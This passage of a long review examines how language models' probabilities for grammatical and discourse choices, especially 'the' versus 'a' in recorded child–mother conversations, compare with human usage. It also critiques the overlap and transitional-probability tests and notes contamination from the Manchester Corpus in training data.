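| "Met the man at the park" or "met at the park the man" | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| "Looked up her question" or "looked her question up" | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| "Sent her a gift" or "sent a gift to her" | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| "To the mall with my sister" or "with my sister to the mall" | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The title's "largely human-like" somewhat overstates correlations of this size, though they were in the expected direction for every model. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. The highest correlation for any choice was 0.65, for the smallest GPT-2 on datives.

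Tur and colleagues expected post-trained models to be closer to people than base models, since developers train them on human feedback, but the base version was closer in ten of the twelve comparisons. This fits earlier evidence that post-training disturbs the probabilities of bare sentences, so it doesn't prove that post-trained models would write less natural sentences.

Two design decisions limit what we can learn from the results. Tur and colleagues dropped pairs on which the raters disagreed strongly, which reduces noise but also removes any pair on which people's preferences really differ. They also used a rank correlation, which would stay the same if all of a model's margins were ten times too large. The test therefore does not detect the kind of overconfidence that model A has in the 70 to 30 example.

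### Active or passive, pronoun or noun

There seems to be no good probability-based study of whether models choose between active and passive as people do in the same context. Existing work on passives covers related questions. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) looks at which verbs allow a passive, which is a question of well-formedness. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) tests priming, the tendency to reuse a structure from a recent sentence, with pairs such as "the actor followed the student" and "the student was followed by the actor". Priming is a context effect, but it depends on the form of the earlier sentence, not on what the listener wants to know.

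Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, counted grammatical features in text that models had written. GPT-4o used passives that leave out who did the action, such as "the window was broken", about half as often as people did, while the base versions of Llama were closer to the human rate. These counts compare only overall rates, and a writer could use passives as often as other people do but put them all in the wrong places.

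Tests of well-formedness also miss the choice between a pronoun and a fuller noun phrase. *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?* (2021) used a model to estimate how easily a reader could guess who or what a text would mention next. Human writers tended to use pronouns and shorter expressions when the next mention was easier to guess. After the study controlled for simple cues, such as how recently the text had mentioned the person, predictability no longer distinguished pronouns from names, although longer noun phrases were still associated with less predictable mentions. Because the study examined only human writers' choices, it leaves open whether a language model would choose "she" or "Anna" where a person would.

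### When there is no dog to refer to

Researchers have done more work on what a text must establish before somebody can say "the dog" or "it". For example, "It has a red collar" makes sense after "Arthur owns a dog", but after "Arthur doesn't own a dog" the sentence is grammatical and makes no sense, because there is no dog for "it" to refer to.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on contrasts like this. Comparing the probability of "It has a red collar" after the two sentences could mislead, since one sentence might simply leave more possible continuations open and make each of them less probable. They therefore added a control that suits both contexts, such as "It is not a big deal", and measured the share of the probability that went to the sentence about the dog:

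Share = P(dog sentence) / (P(dog sentence) + P(control))

The share should be higher after "owns a dog". It was higher for almost all items with "doesn't", and for those with "wants to" and "failed to". But the models were near chance when the contrast was between "I know that" and "I doubt that". People also gave mixed answers to the sentences with "wants to" and "doubt".

A model could pass the simpler items by learning that some kinds of sentence rarely come before "it" used in this way. In a second experiment, each context therefore mentioned two things, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", and the models compared "The dog follows him wherever he goes" with the same sentence about the cat. People chose the expected sentence for almost every item, so a right-or-wrong score is reasonable here even though both sentences are grammatical. The models were less accurate, and their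 answers often depended on the order of the nouns and the two halves of the sentence. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the same noun in all four arrangements for 52.3 per cent of the items, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-3.

Schuster and Linzen also had the two largest models write their own continuations beginning with "The". More than a fifth of these referred to the thing that did not exist. After a sentence about somebody who had failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote "The bag is not stuffed."

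Zhu and Frank (2024) followed this up in *LIEDER* with contexts that introduce one dog, two dogs or none. "The dog is very cute" works after "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog". It doesn't work if neither of them owns a dog. It also doesn't work if both do, because the listener can't tell which dog the speaker means. They tested seven models, including Llama 3 70B and OpenAI's davinci-002, and asked 80 people to rate the same material from 1 to 7.

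The models almost never made mistakes when the context had no dog, but the two-dog context was much harder for them. People's ratings favoured a context in which only John had a dog over the two-dog context 75 per cent of the time, and Llama 3 70B was the only model to do better than chance. Zhu and Frank concluded that the models do not take a second "a dog" to mean a second animal. Changing the context to "Mark owns a different dog" improved the models' accuracy, which supports this conclusion.

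Unlike Schuster and Linzen, Zhu and Frank compared the probability of one sentence across different contexts without a control, so part of the models' difficulty could come from the contexts. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also struggled to favour "The dogs are very cute" over "The dog is very cute" when both followed the same mention of two dogs. Zhu and Frank expected later models to do better.

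The experiment also suggests why the 2022 results were uneven. Models were more accurate when the clause that introduced the dog came immediately before the sentence about it. People also preferred the nearer mention, which is one reason to collect human ratings even when theory supplies a right answer.

These studies keep "the" fixed and vary the context. Vázquez Martínez and Yang used recordings of children to build the reverse test, in which the conversation stays the same and the model chooses between "the" and "a".

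### Learning the form of "let alone" before its meaning

An expression can also have separate rules for where it may appear and what it means. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately for "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". All four link two things on a scale, as in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one".

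The test of form uses changes to a sentence that are grammatical with "and" but not with "let alone". For example, "I could lift a tiny rock, and a huge one" is grammatical, but "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is not. The test checks whether a change lowers a sentence's probability more with "let alone" than with "and".

For meaning, they put one of two sentences after the original:

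- Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one.
- Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one.

Knowing about rocks is enough to predict "easier" whatever came before, so checking only whether a model favours "easier" would not test its understanding of "let alone". Scivetti and colleagues therefore also measured the margin for "easier" after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one". A model passes only if the margin is larger after "let alone" than after "or". If the margin after "or" is 2, a model passes with a margin of 3 after "let alone" and fails with 1.9, although it favours "easier" in both cases.

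Of 36 models tested on both form and meaning, even very small ones did well on form, but those with fewer than about 400 million parameters generally did no better than chance on meaning. Larger models mostly did better, and a few models, the smallest with about 400 million parameters, scored above 90 per cent on both tests. Every model trained on roughly the amount of language a child hears failed the meaning test.

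Scivetti and colleagues then tested 19 copies of Pythia 12B saved during its training. The model's score on form peaked early, but its score on meaning rose above chance much later, well after its BLiMP score had levelled off. Someone relying on BLiMP would therefore have missed most of this learning.

They also tried sentences that contradict common sense, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". A model that understands "let alone" should give more probability to the idea that tiny rocks are harder to lift. Pythia 12B did so, though somewhat less reliably than with sensible sentences. By the end of training, it evidently had some grasp of "let alone" beyond its knowledge of rocks.

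The delay between learning the form of "let alone" and learning its meaning may not be entirely due to the phrase itself, because the meaning test also requires knowledge about size, weight and effort. Pythia's gains on that test correlated with its gains on a separate test of physical relations (0.48). Scivetti and colleagues say that their two tests draw on different parts of the language and do not prove that models learn form and meaning separately.

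## How can a model's use of "the" and "a" be tested in real conversation?

Vázquez Martínez and Yang test a model's use of "the" and "a" by putting it in the child's place in recorded conversations between two-year-olds and their mothers, a method called Contextual Alternative Choice (CAC). These conversations are suitable because the children already used the two words much as adults do, after hearing perhaps 10 to 20 million words, far fewer than most language models are trained on. Two tests from research on child language then measure how the model uses the words.

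### Why child-language research works from recordings

Very young children can't reliably say whether a sentence is grammatical. De Villiers and De Villiers (1974), in *Competence and performance in child language*, compared how children judge, produce, understand and correct sentences, using a single rule of word order throughout. Even a test that avoids the word "grammatical" can be too hard for them. In a famous 1958 test, an experimenter introduces an invented creature called a "wug" and then asks the child what two of them are called. Children learn the plural rule by the age of two, but they do not reliably answer "wugs" until their first years at school.

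Researchers therefore rely mostly on what children say spontaneously. The usual criterion comes from the psychologist Roger Brown, who in 1973 looked at the places where adult grammar requires a particular form, such as the "-s" in "two dogs". He counted a form as learned once a child used it in at least 90 per cent of the places that require it. *A cross-sectional study of the acquisition of grammatical morphemes in child speech* (1973) scored 14 forms in this way for 21 children aged 16 to 40 months.

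The claim that children make almost no errors with determiners applies only to the determiners they say. They hardly ever say things like "the a dog" or "cat the", so they seem to learn determiners almost at once, but they do leave determiners out. Ying (2025), in *Navigating Linguistic Complexity in Acquisition*, counted 2,706 nouns with "the" or "a" in two-year-olds' sentences and 2,599 with no determiner, though some of the bare nouns, as in "I want coffee", need none.

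The psychologist Michael Tomasello and others have also raised a deeper objection to Brown's criterion. A child who has heard "the dog" and "a cookie" hundreds of times could repeat both correctly without knowing any rule about determiners and nouns. Language models raise the same doubt, since they may reproduce phrases from their training text. Whether a child is repeating phrases is nearly impossible to check, because nobody records everything a child hears. If a child says "the pineapple" and the recordings contain only "a pineapple", the child may have put the words together or may have heard the phrase when the recorder was off.

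### Overlap, and why it is usually low

One way around this is to measure how freely a child combines the words with nouns. If children know that "the" and "a" both go with any singular noun, the same nouns should appear with both. Overlap is the share of noun types in a sample that do. In *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024) give the example of a child who says "a dog", "a sock", "the dog" and "the plant". Only one of the three nouns, "dog", appears with both, so the overlap is 1/3.

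Overlap in young children's speech is usually between 20 and 40 per cent, lower than in their caretakers' speech. Some researchers took this as evidence that children had memorised particular combinations. However, Yang (2013) pointed out in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language* that overlap is only about 25 per cent in the Brown Corpus (no relation to Brown's criterion), a large collection of printed English whose professional writers surely know how determiners work.

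Overlap is low for two reasons unrelated to memorisation. The first is Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The second most common noun occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. A few nouns therefore account for much of what people say, while many occur only once in a sample and so can't occur with both determiners. In the Brown Corpus, over 40 per cent of distinct words occur only once.

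The other reason is that most nouns have a favourite determiner. People say "the bathroom" far more than "a bathroom", but "a bath" more than "the bath". Children needn't learn these preferences as part of grammar, since they reflect how houses and daily routines work. Vázquez Martínez and Yang measure the preference across a whole sample as its bias, b:

b = Σ max(count with "the", count with "a") / Σ (count with "the" + count with "a")

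Both sums run over all the nouns. Suppose a child says "the dog" six times, "a dog" twice and "the bathroom" four times. Each noun's more frequent article accounts for 6 + 4 = 10 of the 12 combinations, so b is 0.83. In a corpus of about a billion words of American English, b is 0.82.

### How much overlap a grammar should produce

Yang proposed calculating how much overlap a speaker would produce by combining determiners and nouns freely, and comparing that with the overlap actually observed. The calculation is like drawing marbles from two urns, one holding a marble for each determiner and the other a marble for each noun. The speaker draws one marble from each urn, notes the pair, puts both back and repeats this S times. The expected overlap is the share of noun marbles that, on average, will have been drawn with both determiners.

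For a sample with N different nouns, Zipf's law gives the probability of drawing the noun of rank r:

p_r = 1 / (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

The chance that this noun occurs with both determiners is then:

E_r = 1 − (1 − p_r)^S − [(1 − (1 − b)p_r)^S − (1 − p_r)^S] − [(1 − b × p_r)^S − (1 − p_r)^S]

The formula subtracts from 1 the probabilities of the three ways a noun can fail to appear with both determiners. The noun may never appear, it may appear only with its more common determiner (the first square bracket), or it may appear only with the other one (the second). Averaging E_r over all N nouns gives the expected overlap.

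With 20 combinations, four nouns and a bias of 0.8, H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, so the most common noun has a probability of 0.48.

| Rank of noun | Probability per draw | Never comes up | Only with favourite | Only with the other | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
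| 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The average of the last column is about 0.56, so a speaker with a perfect command of determiners would, on average, use only a little over half of these nouns with both "the" and "a". If the same speaker kept talking until there were 80 combinations, the expected overlap would rise to 0.94 with no change in grammar. The expected overlap also differs between real samples. The formula predicts 0.13 for Dominic, a child in the recordings who produced 323 combinations with 123 nouns, and 0.49 for Carl, who produced 3,684 with 407 nouns and had a lower bias.

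The formula is slightly off because it counts a noun that never comes up as a noun without overlap, even though N is the number of nouns that came up in the sample. Counting only those nouns would raise the figure in the example from 0.56 to 0.58.

If a child's observed overlap is close to the expected value, the sample is consistent with a grammar that combines the words freely. The test needs only S, N and b, so researchers can use it without knowing what the child has heard or what text a model has read.

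### Can the test catch a memoriser?

Yang simulated a learner that only memorised, storing the determiner–noun pairs in 1.1 million English utterances addressed to children, roughly what a child may have heard by the two-word stage. For each of nine real children, Yang drew stored pairs at random, common ones more often, until there were as many as in the child's sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The simulated learner's overlap was lower than the real child's in all nine cases. A real learner can fail the test too, as the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky did. Nim had been taught signs from American Sign Language, but combined them much less freely than the formula predicts for a learner following a rule.

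The 2026 version would miss one kind of memoriser. Yang's original calculation assumed that nouns favour one determiner by a fixed ratio of about 2.5 to 1, whereas Vázquez Martínez and Yang measure the bias, b, in each sample. A learner who had stored exactly one determiner for each noun would have an overlap of 0 and a bias of 1. With b = 1, the formula also predicts an overlap of 0, so the learner would pass. A pass is therefore meaningful only if the bias is close to its value in ordinary English.

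The wider dispute about children continues. Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013) controlled for sample size and the nouns sampled, and still found lower overlap in children than in their caretakers, though the gap narrowed with age. Meylan, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category*, fitted a statistical model to the speech of children, some of them very young, and also found that free combination starts low and grows. Vázquez Martínez and Yang object that such methods rely on the small part of a child's input that was recorded, and that the 2017 model did not settle on an answer in most of the cases it covered.

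Alhama and colleagues use a simpler standard, which a child meets by saying both "the" and "a" with at least two different nouns. Of 64 children, 63 met it, at an average age of about 30 months. A child could still have memorised all four phrases. The researchers therefore also trained a small model on speech to children, because they could check every phrase it had seen. The model predicted combinations that were not in its training data.

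### Putting a model in the child's place

CAC uses the Manchester Corpus, which contains transcripts of 12 English children aged about two to three. According to Lieven, Pine and colleagues, who helped to collect it, researchers recorded each child at home for an hour twice every three weeks for a year. The children played with their mothers, half the time with their own toys and half with toys the researcher had brought.

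The method has three steps:

1. A program finds every place where the child said "the", "a" or "an" with a singular noun.
2. The model receives the conversation from that recording session up to this point, or as much of it as fits, and the child's own sentence with the choice of determiner left open.
3. The researchers read the model's probabilities for "the" and for "a" or "an", which count as one option, and scale them so that they add up to one.

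The last step depends on the type of model. For a masked model such as BERT, which fills in missing words, the researchers replace the child's determiner with a blank and read the probabilities at that position. For T5, an encoder–decoder model that reads text with one part of the network and writes with another, they replace the determiner with a placeholder and score each determiner as the text that fills it.

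GPT-2 and similar models read from left to right, so the probability they give a determiner doesn't depend on the noun that follows. The researchers therefore write out the child's sentence once with each determiner and compare the probabilities of the whole versions. For example, one child in the corpus says "Train's had a carwash". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Train's had" a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 and "a" a probability of 0.30. The share for "the" is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14. If "carwash" has a probability of 0.004 after "the" and 0.002 after "a", multiplying gives 0.0002 for "the carwash" and 0.0006 for "a carwash", and the share for "the" rises to 0.25. Scoring the whole sentence lets the noun affect the result, as it could have affected the child's choice.

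Earlier comparisons of models and children gave the models much less context. Alhama and colleagues blanked out the determiner in sentences like "Where is the stroller", showed the model only that sentence, and kept only its most likely word. La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, gave a model single lines of a parent's speech, let it continue for up to 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and counted the determiners. Neither design can show whether a model takes account of what the other speaker has just said.

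CAC still leaves out what the child could see. The Manchester recordings are audio only, and the transcripts add notes about the scene only where the words would otherwise be unclear. A child may say "the dog" because a toy dog is lying on the floor, which a model cannot detect from the transcript. This might make the task unfair, but an experiment with people suggests that the words usually carry enough information. Ying asked 211 adults to fill in a missing determiner in excerpts from conversations between mothers and children aged two to four. When the child had said "the", the adults chose it 84 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the age group, compared with 77 to 90 per cent when the mother had said it. The adults' task was easier than the models' in some ways and harder in others, because they saw only short excerpts and Ying had removed repetitions and set phrases, which CAC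 does not do.

### What is lost by keeping only the winner

The child said one determiner at each point, while the model gives a probability to each of the two. Vázquez Martínez and Yang calculate the average result the model would produce if it chose each determiner at random according to these probabilities, rather than simply treating the more probable one as its choice.

For a noun that occurs k times, with probabilities p₁ to p_k for "the", the expected overlap is:

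1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k) − ((1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k))

Multiplying the probabilities of "the" across a noun's occurrences gives the chance that the model uses "the" every time, and doing the same for "a" gives the chance that it uses "a" every time. Suppose a noun occurs twice and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 the first time and 0.6 the second. The chance of "the" both times is 0.54 and the chance of "a" both times is 0.04, which leaves an overlap of 0.42, the chance of one of each. Counting only the more probable determiner each time would give "the" twice, so the overlap would fall to 0 and the bias would rise from 0.75, the average of the two probabilities, to 1. The model would then seem to have tied the noun to one determiner when it had not.

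The model's overlap is the average of these values over all the nouns in a child's sample. The researchers compare it with the formula's prediction, calculated using the model's own bias. They do this separately for each of the 12 children and test whether the two figures differ significantly. The model passes if they do not, although a test on 12 children can miss a real difference.

### Keeping or changing the determiner

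Speakers need to do more than combine "the" and "a" freely with nouns. Someone who chose between them by tossing a coin would do that and still talk very oddly. The second test therefore measures how often a speaker changes the determiner when repeating a noun that the other speaker has just used with "the" or "a". Lila Gleitman and Charles Yang proposed this measure in 2022 and called it the transitional probability of reference (TPR).

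Vázquez Martínez and Yang give four examples, all with a mother speaking first:

| Mother's phrase | Child's phrase | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| the dog | the dog | No |
| a gate | a gate | No |
| an itch | the itch | Yes |
| the carwash | a carwash | Yes |

The TPR of this tiny sample is 0.5. In the "dog" exchange, about the dog and the little boy, "a dog" would have been a strange reply. In the "itch" exchange, the mother asks "Have you ever had an itch?" and the child answers "That's the itch over there". The child has a particular itch in mind, so repeating "an" would be grammatical but would not fit.

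The rules of English don't determine a correct TPR, so the benchmark is how often adults change the determiner when they talk to each other. The rate was 0.215 across 1,615 opportunities in recorded conversations. Using this benchmark for children, and for models in a child's place, assumes that people need to keep or shift a reference about as often whoever is talking. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide what a child was thinking about in each exchange, which is slow and subjective.

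For a model, the TPR is the average probability it gives to the determiner that the caretaker did not use:

TPR = (1/T) × Σ P(the determiner that the caretaker did not use)

T is the number of exchanges. Here are four invented ones:

| Caretaker said | Model's probability of "the" | Probability of a change | Winner | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9 | 0.1 | the | No |
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 | a | No |
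| a | 0.7 | 0.7 | the | Yes |
| the | 0.4 | 0.6 | a | Yes |

The probabilities give a TPR of 1.6 / 4 = 0.40, but counting winners gives 0.50. Counting winners can also underestimate the TPR, and by much more. If a model gave the caretaker's determiner a probability of 0.6 every time, its TPR would again be 0.40, but counting winners would give 0.

A model that chose between "the" and "a" by coin toss would have a TPR of 0.5, well above the human rate. A model that always copied the caretaker's determiner would have a TPR of 0. But if people change the determiner in 21.5 per cent of these exchanges, the copying model would still match them in 78.5 per cent, which might look like a good score on a forced-choice test.

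TPR has the opposite weakness. Like any overall rate, it can match the human figure even if the model changes the determiner in the wrong exchanges. Vázquez Martínez and Yang also report how often the child used the determiner to which each model gave the higher probability, which would reveal such errors.

### Where the method stops

The overlap formula works only for a class with exactly two members. Vázquez Martínez and Yang say the mathematics becomes intractable once "this" and "that" are added to "the" and "a". The formula also assumes that every member of one class can combine with every member of the other, which is not true of many grammatical choices. "John resembles Bill" has no passive, for example, and some verbs of giving allow only one of the two orders in "gave Mary the book" and "gave the book to Mary". Low overlap among such verbs could reflect the rules of English rather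 than a failure to learn them. Researchers could still use CAC to read a model's probabilities for these choices in real conversations, but they would need a different benchmark.

Even determiners don't fit the assumption perfectly. Nouns like "flour" readily take "the" but rarely "a", and Alhama and colleagues note that work on determiners has left out this exception for simplicity.

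## What did the determiner tests find, and how firm is the finding?

Two-year-olds and their mothers used "the" and "a" much as both benchmarks predict, but only two of 45 language models did. The result for people agrees with Yang's 2013 finding. The result for models is less clear-cut than it sounds, because several models that failed scored nearly the same as the two that passed.

### Children and their mothers

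Vázquez Martínez and Yang first ran both tests on the children and mothers in the recordings. The 12 children's overlap averaged 0.251, and the formula predicted 0.242. If the children combined determiners and nouns freely, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.527). The mothers' overlap was 0.301, and the formula predicted 0.320 (p = 0.191).

The mothers' overlap was significantly higher than the children's, which some researchers take as a sign that children's determiners are not yet adult-like. Vázquez Martínez and Yang attribute the difference to the amount of talk. The mothers produced about 6.2 determiner–noun combinations for each different noun and the children about 4.2, so the mothers' nouns had more chances to occur with both determiners. Within each group, speakers who produced more combinations per noun also had higher overlap. The dispute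 remains open because Pine and colleagues controlled for sample size and still found a gap.

On the functional test, the children changed the determiner their mothers had just used in 22.6 per cent of exchanges, and the mothers changed the children's in 20.0 per cent. Neither figure differs significantly from the 21.5 per cent found between adults. The rates for individual children ranged from 14.5 per cent for Joel to 30.7 per cent for John.

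### The 45 models

The models were trained on between 1 million and 156 billion words. Most of the models came from the BabyLM challenge, and the rest were older ones such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The table shows results for the people and eight of the models. "Agreement" is how often the model gave the higher probability to the determiner the child had used.

| Speaker or model | Training text | Agreement with child | Overlap (expected) | TPR | Formal test | Functional test |
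|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | | | 0.251 (0.242) | 0.226 | Pass | Pass |
| Mothers | | | 0.301 (0.320) | 0.200 | Pass | Pass |
| ltg-bert-bnc | 100 million words | 86.6% | 0.314 (0.287) | 0.225 | Pass | Pass |
| roberta-base | 30 billion words | 85.3% | 0.323 (0.292) | 0.239 | Pass | Pass |
| t5-base | 156 billion words | 84.6% | 0.347 (0.304) | 0.239 | Fail | Pass |
| GPT-BERT, 100M baseline | 100 million words | 89.8% | 0.314 (0.288) | 0.247 | Pass | Fail |
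| BabyLlama, 10M | 10 million words | 87.0% | 0.327 (0.296) | 0.257 | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion tokens | 83.5% | 0.349 (0.305) | 0.252 | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-BERT small | 10 million words | 62.6% | 0.185 (0.185) | 0.431 | Pass | Fail |
| BabyBERTa-1 | 5 million words | 58.0% | 0.014 (0.014) | 0.497 | Pass | Fail |

The full table has 49 rows, with two models appearing twice. In 30 rows the model passes the formal test, and several of these models were trained on about as many words as a two-year-old has heard. Only ltg-bert-bnc and roberta-base pass both tests. Both had far more text than a child gets, though ltg-bert-bnc's 100 million words, which it went through many hundreds of times, are only five to ten times the child's 10 to 20 million.

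Vázquez Martínez and Yang consider the GPT-BERT baseline trained on 100 million words the most telling case. It matched the child's choice 89.8 per cent of the time, more often than any other model, but failed the functional test (p = 0.041). They conclude that a high score on a classification test does not rigorously demonstrate adult-like knowledge. They also object that young children cannot supply judgements for a model to match.

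### What a pass on the formal test is worth

Four of the 30 passes are uninformative. The three BabyBERTa models and one version of GPT-BERT nearly always chose "a", so their observed and predicted overlap were both close to zero. Vázquez Martínez and Yang point this out and set the four aside.

Some of the other models that pass are weak too. Two RoBERTa models trained on only a million words pass the formal test, but they agree with the children only about 60 per cent of the time, and always choosing "a" would give 58 per cent. GPT-BERT small has the closest match between observed and expected overlap in the table (p = 0.997), with agreement of 62.6 per cent. Both options in a CAC slot are grammatical, so a model can't make the kind of error a child could make. To pass, it only has to avoid tying nouns to particular determiners, which it can do while paying little attention to the noun.

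The failures are just as hard to interpret. The test is meant to catch models that memorise, whose overlap should be too low, but in all 19 failing rows the overlap is too high. These models spread their probability over "the" and "a" for the same noun more than the formula predicts. Part of the excess may come from the formula, which gives a slightly low expected overlap because it counts nouns that never come up.

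The researchers' method of calculating a model's bias probably makes the test more lenient. A noun that a child says once counts as fully tied to one determiner, but a noun that occurs once in the model's test has a bias of only 0.6 if the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6. The model's bias is therefore lower than if it had to pick a word each time, and this raises the expected overlap. The models' observed overlap is nearly always above the expected value already, so making them pick would widen the gap and could turn some passes into failures.

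### Do accuracy and discourse use come apart?

Vázquez Martínez and Yang distinguish agreement with the child, formal productivity and discourse use, and say that success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The formal test does seem separate from the other two. T5-base fails it despite 84.6 per cent agreement with the child, while the million-word models pass it with agreement of around 60 per cent.

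Vázquez Martínez and Yang do not report how closely agreement and TPR are related, but a new calculation from their 49 rows gives a correlation of −0.95. Models that nearly always choose "a" have 58 per cent agreement and a TPR of about 0.50, because the mothers had said "the" in about half the exchanges. As agreement rises towards 90 per cent, TPR falls towards 0.25.

The RoBERTa models show this most cleanly, because they share a basic design and none had seen the test recordings. The figures below are averages of the published results for each amount of training text. The models trained on a million words are also smaller than the others.

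| Training words | Number of models | Agreement with child | TPR | Passed formal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 59.4% | 0.470 | 2 |
| 10 million | 3 | 72.6% | 0.351 | 3 |
| 100 million | 3 | 78.8% | 0.278 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 79.6% | 0.282 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 1 | 85.3% | 0.239 | 1 |

More text mostly improves agreement and TPR together, while the formal test hardly responds to it.

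The link between agreement and TPR is largely arithmetic. The children kept their mothers' determiner in 77.4 per cent of exchanges and changed it in 22.6 per cent. Suppose a model copies the child's choices but gets a random 10 per cent of them wrong. The errors turn repetitions into changes in 7.7 per cent of exchanges and changes into repetitions in 2.3 per cent, so the TPR rises from 0.23 to 0.28. With 30 per cent errors it would be about 0.39. Random mistakes of any kind push TPR towards 0.5, so a high TPR isn't necessarily evidence of a special difficulty with discourse.

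Among the 12 rows with agreement above 83 per cent, the correlation between agreement and TPR is only about −0.2, so the claim that the two measures diverge depends on this group. Uncertainty in a model's choices could produce the same pattern, because agreement depends only on which determiner is more probable, while TPR is calculated from the probabilities themselves. If a model always gave the child's determiner a probability of 0.85, it would agree with the child every time and still have a TPR of 0.31, which would fail.

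The differences within this group are also small. With 12 children and the usual spread between them, a model passes if its average TPR is within about 0.03 of 0.215. So 0.239 passes and 0.247 fails, although the two rates are practically the same. A model whose true rate was 0.245 would pass with about half of all possible samples of 12 children, so a pass means only that the researchers did not detect a difference.

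The verdicts also depend on the benchmark. The models stood in for the children, whose rate in these exchanges was 0.226, but Vázquez Martínez and Yang compared them with the adult rate of 0.215. If the published averages were compared with 0.226 instead, five more rows would pass the functional test. Three of the five also pass the formal test, so the number of models passing both would rise from two to five. Comparing each model with each child separately would be better than using either benchmark, and it might be stricter.

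TPR can also be too generous because it is an overall rate. A model that changed the mother's determiner at random 21.5 per cent of the time would pass perfectly, yet it would agree with speakers in only about two thirds of the exchanges (0.785² + 0.215² = 0.66). The models that passed are not doing this, since they agree with the children about 85 per cent of the time. But that figure covers every place where a child used a determiner, and agreement in the exchanges that count towards TPR would be more informative.

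### One network, two verdicts

GPT-BERT models can both predict the next word and fill in a blank, and Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested two of them both ways. When they compared whole sentences, the 100-million-word version agreed with the child 88.9 per cent of the time and had a TPR of 0.251. When the same model filled in a blank, it agreed 58.1 per cent of the time and had a TPR of 0.485, about the same as always choosing "a". The 10-million-word version's agreement fell similarly, from 85.6 to 58.2 per cent.

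The network's knowledge can't have changed between the two runs, so the low scores reflect how the researchers drew it out.

This matters for the paper's main claim about small training sets, which is that models trained on 10 million words choose determiners as if at random. Vázquez Martínez and Yang give GPT-BERT small and ltgbert-10m-2024 as examples, with TPRs above 0.43, but they scored both by filling in a blank. The three best next-word models at that size have TPRs of 0.257 to 0.267 and agree with the child 86 to 87 per cent of the time. They narrowly fail the functional test, but their choices are clearly not random.

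### Models that had read the recordings

Those three models had an advantage, however, because the BabyLM training sets contain material from the Manchester Corpus, which is also the test material. A model trained on a conversation may reproduce what the child said next. According to the researchers' list, 20 of the 45 models had the corpus in their training text, another five possibly did, and for two it is unknown.

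This casts the most doubt on the highest agreement scores. Four rows show higher agreement with the children than ltg-bert-bnc does, and all four are for models whose training data included the corpus. The 89.8 per cent score is one of them, so the paper's best example of a model that classifies well may be accurate partly because it memorised the corpus.

It casts less doubt on the two models that passed both tests, because neither was trained on the recordings. Exposure to the recordings also doesn't guarantee success. A sister model of ltg-bert-bnc has the same number of parameters and processed the same amount of text in training, but its text came from BabyLM and included the Manchester Corpus. It agreed with the children 77.4 per cent of the time and had a TPR of 0.314. ltg-bert-bnc was trained on the British National Corpus, which includes transcribed British conversation. That may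 have helped it match British children, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Other studies of determiners in models

Researchers had measured determiners in neural networks before. In *Assessing the Linguistic Productivity of Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, Phillips and Hodas (2017) trained a network to reproduce sentences spoken to children. When they set it to generalise more, its overlap (the share of nouns it used with both "a" and "the") came close to that of adults. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) searched text written by models for nouns with a determiner they had never had in training. Every model produced some, such as "tilefish" with "a", so the models were not simply repeating stored pairs.

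The closest comparison with CAC is *Linguistic Productivity* (Alhama, Foushee and colleagues, 2023), which used the same recordings. It trained a very small masked model on the mothers' speech, about 1.8 million words, and had the model fill in the determiners in the children's sentences one at a time. The model produced "the" or "a" 91 per cent of the time and the child's exact determiner 67.9 per cent of the time, so when it chose one of the two, it was right about three times in four. That is better than the million-word RoBERTa models, perhaps because its training speech came from the same families as the test sentences.

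Some of the model's errors show the effect of leaving out the conversation. For example, the child said "I see a moon" and the model chose "I see the moon". Either could be right, depending on what the mother had just said, which was not in the model's input.

The model's overlap was closer to the children's than to the mothers'. In a second set of recordings, of 64 American children, the age at which the model first used both determiners with two different nouns correlated with the age at which each child did (0.71). The researchers conclude that a learner can learn to use determiners productively from speech alone, with no inborn categories.

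This age of onset is sensitive to how much a child says. In the follow-up study, Alhama and colleagues cut each child's first productive session down to the largest number of determiners the child had produced in any earlier session. The child then met the criterion only 20 per cent of the time, and the model 18 per cent. They stress that these rates are above the zero of the earlier sessions, but that zero is true by definition, and the child's onset disappears four times out of five in the smaller sample. Much of the match between model and child may therefore arise because both worked with the same sentences from the same increasingly talkative children.

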